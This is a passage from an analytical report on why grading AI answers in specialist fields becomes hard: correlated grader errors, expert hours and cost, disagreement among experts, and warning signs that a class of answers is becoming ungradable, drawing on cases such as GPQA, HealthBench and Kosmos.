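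Errors that specialists share limit how accurate a panel can be. Suppose all the specialists in a field learned the same outdated rule, which makes them misjudge 15% of answers. If each specialist is right 75% of the time overall, each is right about 88% of the time on the other answers. A majority of three is then right 82% of the time overall and a majority of five 84%, and no panel from this field can exceed 85%.

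AI graders share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. Kohli measured how much independent information the panel provided:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth only 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent.

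People's errors seem to be less correlated. Kohli estimates that ten people's votes on the same sentences were worth four to six independent votes. But those people were judging ordinary language. Specialists in a tiny field may have studied under the same few teachers, which could make their errors more correlated.

Choosing models from different companies doesn't remove the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three leading models from different developers, each 91% to 93% accurate. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three votes were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Hossain and colleagues also built a panel of ten judges by running five weaker models with two prompts each. In up to 28% of comparisons using that panel, counting every vote as independent produced a statistically significant difference that a proper test did not find.

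More effective votes do not always mean better verdicts. A mixed panel of six leading models and five weaker ones had 3.8 effective votes but was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as the majority's verdicts get worse. A developer who looked only at the average could miss a group of specialists who all make the same mistake.

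Underspecified questions are a different problem, because a majority can't supply missing information. In the discarded physics question about metal fatigue, the answer depended on whether the maximum number of cycles was one million or ten million. If physicists are evenly split between these conventions, a panel of five will return a verdict, but a new panel will reverse it half the time, and the same is true of panels of 501. Stating the number of cycles in the question would solve the problem.

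Asking graders to mark the same answers twice would help show whether more graders are worth paying for. If graders often contradict themselves, much of the disagreement between them is random and will average out as more are added. If they repeat their verdicts, they probably hold different views or fill in missing information differently. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest this experiment for HealthBench and think graders contradicting themselves could account for 20% to 40% of the variation they could not explain.

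### From error rates to expert hours

The table compares the number of answers needed with the time specialists have. It assumes two systems with scores near 60%, one grader per answer and 20 minutes per reading. The 120 internists are about one in a thousand of those in the US, and the two smaller groups come from the earlier example of grading 10,000 answers.

| What the graders must detect | Total hours | Hours for each of 120 internists | Hours for each of 20 people from a field of 200 | Hours for each of 8 people with two rare certificates |
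|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 4-point gap, perfect graders | 1,538 | 13 | 77 | 192 |
| A 4-point gap, e = 0.25 | 6,444 | 54 | 322 | 806 |
| A 2-point gap, e = 0.25 | 25,844 | 215 | 1,292 | 3,231 |

For internal medicine, even the workload in the last row is manageable. Split among 1,200 internists, it would take about 22 hours each and, at the rates quoted earlier, cost roughly $3 million to $4 million in total. The 20 people from the small field would each have to grade full time for almost eight months, and the eight with two certificates for more than a year and a half. If those eight spent two-fifths of their working time on grading, they could do enough in a year to detect a 4-point gap, but they could not do enough in a year to detect a 2-point gap even working full time.

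The small field would also need about 39,000 questions to detect the 2-point gap. At half an hour each, the average writing time for GPQA, writing them would take another 19,000 hours. Giving both systems the same questions can reduce the number somewhat, because many questions will be hard for both.

AI graders may not save enough time. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the AI judge is no more capable than the model it grades, even the best correction cannot reduce the number of trusted marks needed by more than half. Halving the 3,231 hours would still leave each of the eight specialists with about 80% of a working year of work.

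These calculations give us a numerical test of whether a class of answers is ungradable:

1. Choose the smallest gap between systems that matters.
2. Estimate the graders' error rates, including any difference in how they treat the two systems.
3. Calculate the hours needed and compare them with the hours that willing specialists can give at an affordable price.

If grading takes more expert hours than are available, the answers are ungradable for that purpose, though a larger budget or faster readings could change this. More hours will not help if the graders might favor one system by as much as the gap between the systems. The developer would have to remove the bias, for example by giving all the answers the same format.

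### Which limit came first

The cost of expert checking limited GPQA first, since a third validator would have removed most of the flawed questions whose listed answers two validators had matched by luck. Models only later overtook the experts and approached the ceiling set by expert agreement.

Reviewing time was the first limit for *Humanity's Last Exam*, because reviewers could leave a rationale unverified if checking it would take more than five minutes. The shortage of specialists and the unclear questions became obvious only when Zhai and colleagues tried to repair the exam. Among the items that failed their first stage, more than 92% of the question statements in mathematics and in biology and medicine were valid, compared with only 30% in physics, where most of the rest were uncertain.

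In HealthBench, disagreement among graders was the first limit on grading. OpenAI had recruited 262 physicians, but the people who marked replies still disagreed on more than a fifth of the cases. In the Boston study and Microsoft's experiment, the AI outperformed the physicians it was compared with before grading became difficult. Researchers could still grade the AI in both studies because they had a final diagnosis to check its answers against.

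The first limit for Kosmos was the time needed to check its work. An average run includes 166 data analyses and 1,500 papers. Mitchener and colleagues assume that a scientist needs two hours for each analysis and 15 minutes to read each paper, so repeating a whole run would take about 700 hours. They had scientists check 102 statements instead.

In virology, experts' low scores became a problem before a shortage of experts did. SecureBio found dozens of virologists to contribute questions, but virologists matched the answer key so rarely that a second virologist's independent answer could do little to confirm it.

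The order in which these problems arise therefore depends on the field. In a large specialty with open-ended answers, disagreement probably comes first, followed by models that outperform the experts, while cost and shortage matter much less. On short-answer tests, the cost of checking the answer key tends to come first, and disagreement matters most once models score near the top of the scale. For new research, the time needed to repeat the work comes first. The hours table suggests that shortage would come first in a tiny field, but none of the cases shows this directly.

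That gap in the evidence may come from how people build tests. A team that can't find specialists to write and check questions will probably choose another field or never finish the test. Most of the cases in this comparison are projects that found enough experts to begin, so they understate how often a shortage of experts is the first obstacle.

### Whether scarcity is the main limit

One rival view is that disagreement among specialists, rather than their scarcity, limits grading, because more specialists would only produce more conflicting marks. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which radiologists' disagreement rates stayed at about 30% to 40% across specialties and ways of measuring a patient's response. HealthBench also supports this view for large specialties.

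When specialists disagree at random, a developer can compensate by having more answers graded, but only if there are enough specialists to grade them. The physicians at NYU Langone disagreed about individual answers, yet all twelve rated the general-purpose models above the clinical products. Disagreement is a separate limit from scarcity only when more grading can't reduce it, as with an underspecified question or a lasting split between schools of thought.

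Another rival view is that a few specialists can check many answers, because checking is easier than answering. This is often true. If each reading took five minutes instead of 20, the eight specialists' 3,231 hours would fall to about 808.

Kosmos's evaluators worked without its code, so they had to check a data analysis by doing a new one. Access to the code would probably have saved time, but it might also have led them to accept a mistake they would have avoided on their own. Faster checking doesn't necessarily reduce the error rate, and a quick reading may increase it.

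Confirmed outcomes could also replace expert judgment. They nearly eliminated disagreement in Microsoft's test, but they are scarce. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published about 36 suitable cases a year. Even with perfect grading, distinguishing a system that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 84% of the time would take about 1,400 cases per system, which the journal would need about 40 years to publish.

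Hospital records could supply more cases, but using them would take specialists' time, and a final diagnosis covers only part of a patient's care. David Reich, the chief clinical officer of Mount Sinai Health System, told Michigan Public that outcomes in real clinical medicine are "much more subtle and perhaps more diverse". Trials could measure those outcomes, but Reich says such trials are very challenging to design.

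In tiny fields, and for research that graders have to repeat, the first limit on grading is most likely a shortage of experts. In internal medicine and other large specialties, the evidence suggests that the first limit is disagreement among experts.

### Warning signs

Several changes would suggest that a class of answers is becoming ungradable:

- The share of questions that experts can't settle grows from one audit to the next. In *HLE-Verified* it was 28%. A later team could recruit the expertise listed for each of these questions and see whether that settles them.
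- Experts' edits no longer improve the AI's answers. The account of HealthBench in The Decoder suggests that physicians were near this point by April 2025.
- Specialists match the key less often than leading models do, as in virology.
- Agreement falls as the models improve. On the Chinese medical benchmark *ClinConsensus*, physicians' agreement already varied with the model that wrote the answers.
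- Replacing a few graders changes the ranking of the systems. *STABLEVAL* (2026) treats stable rankings as a goal in their own right, since finding the most likely mark for each answer doesn't guarantee them. A developer can check stability by leaving out one grader at a time.
- Experts can no longer confirm or reject suspected errors in a key. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) uses unusual patterns in models' scores to flag questions for expert review, and reviewers found evident flaws in up to 84% of those flagged. A growing share that reviewers couldn't decide either way would be a bad sign.
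- Graders miss more of the errors that researchers insert on purpose. In the experiment by Farrow and colleagues, three model graders gave the same results for the four easiest types of error, including missed contraindications, but agreed less about the types that were hardest to detect.

No single sign is conclusive. Agreement could fall because a developer hired less careful graders, and experts' edits could stop helping because the rubric rewards long answers. If several signs appear together, and persist after the developer has clarified the questions and hired specialists closer to the topic, the field is probably close to ungradable.

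Outsiders can see most of these signs only if developers publish enough about their graders. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many graders they used, what qualifications the graders had, how they were recruited and how well they agreed with each other. The technical report on Kosmos, for example, does not state how well its graders agreed.
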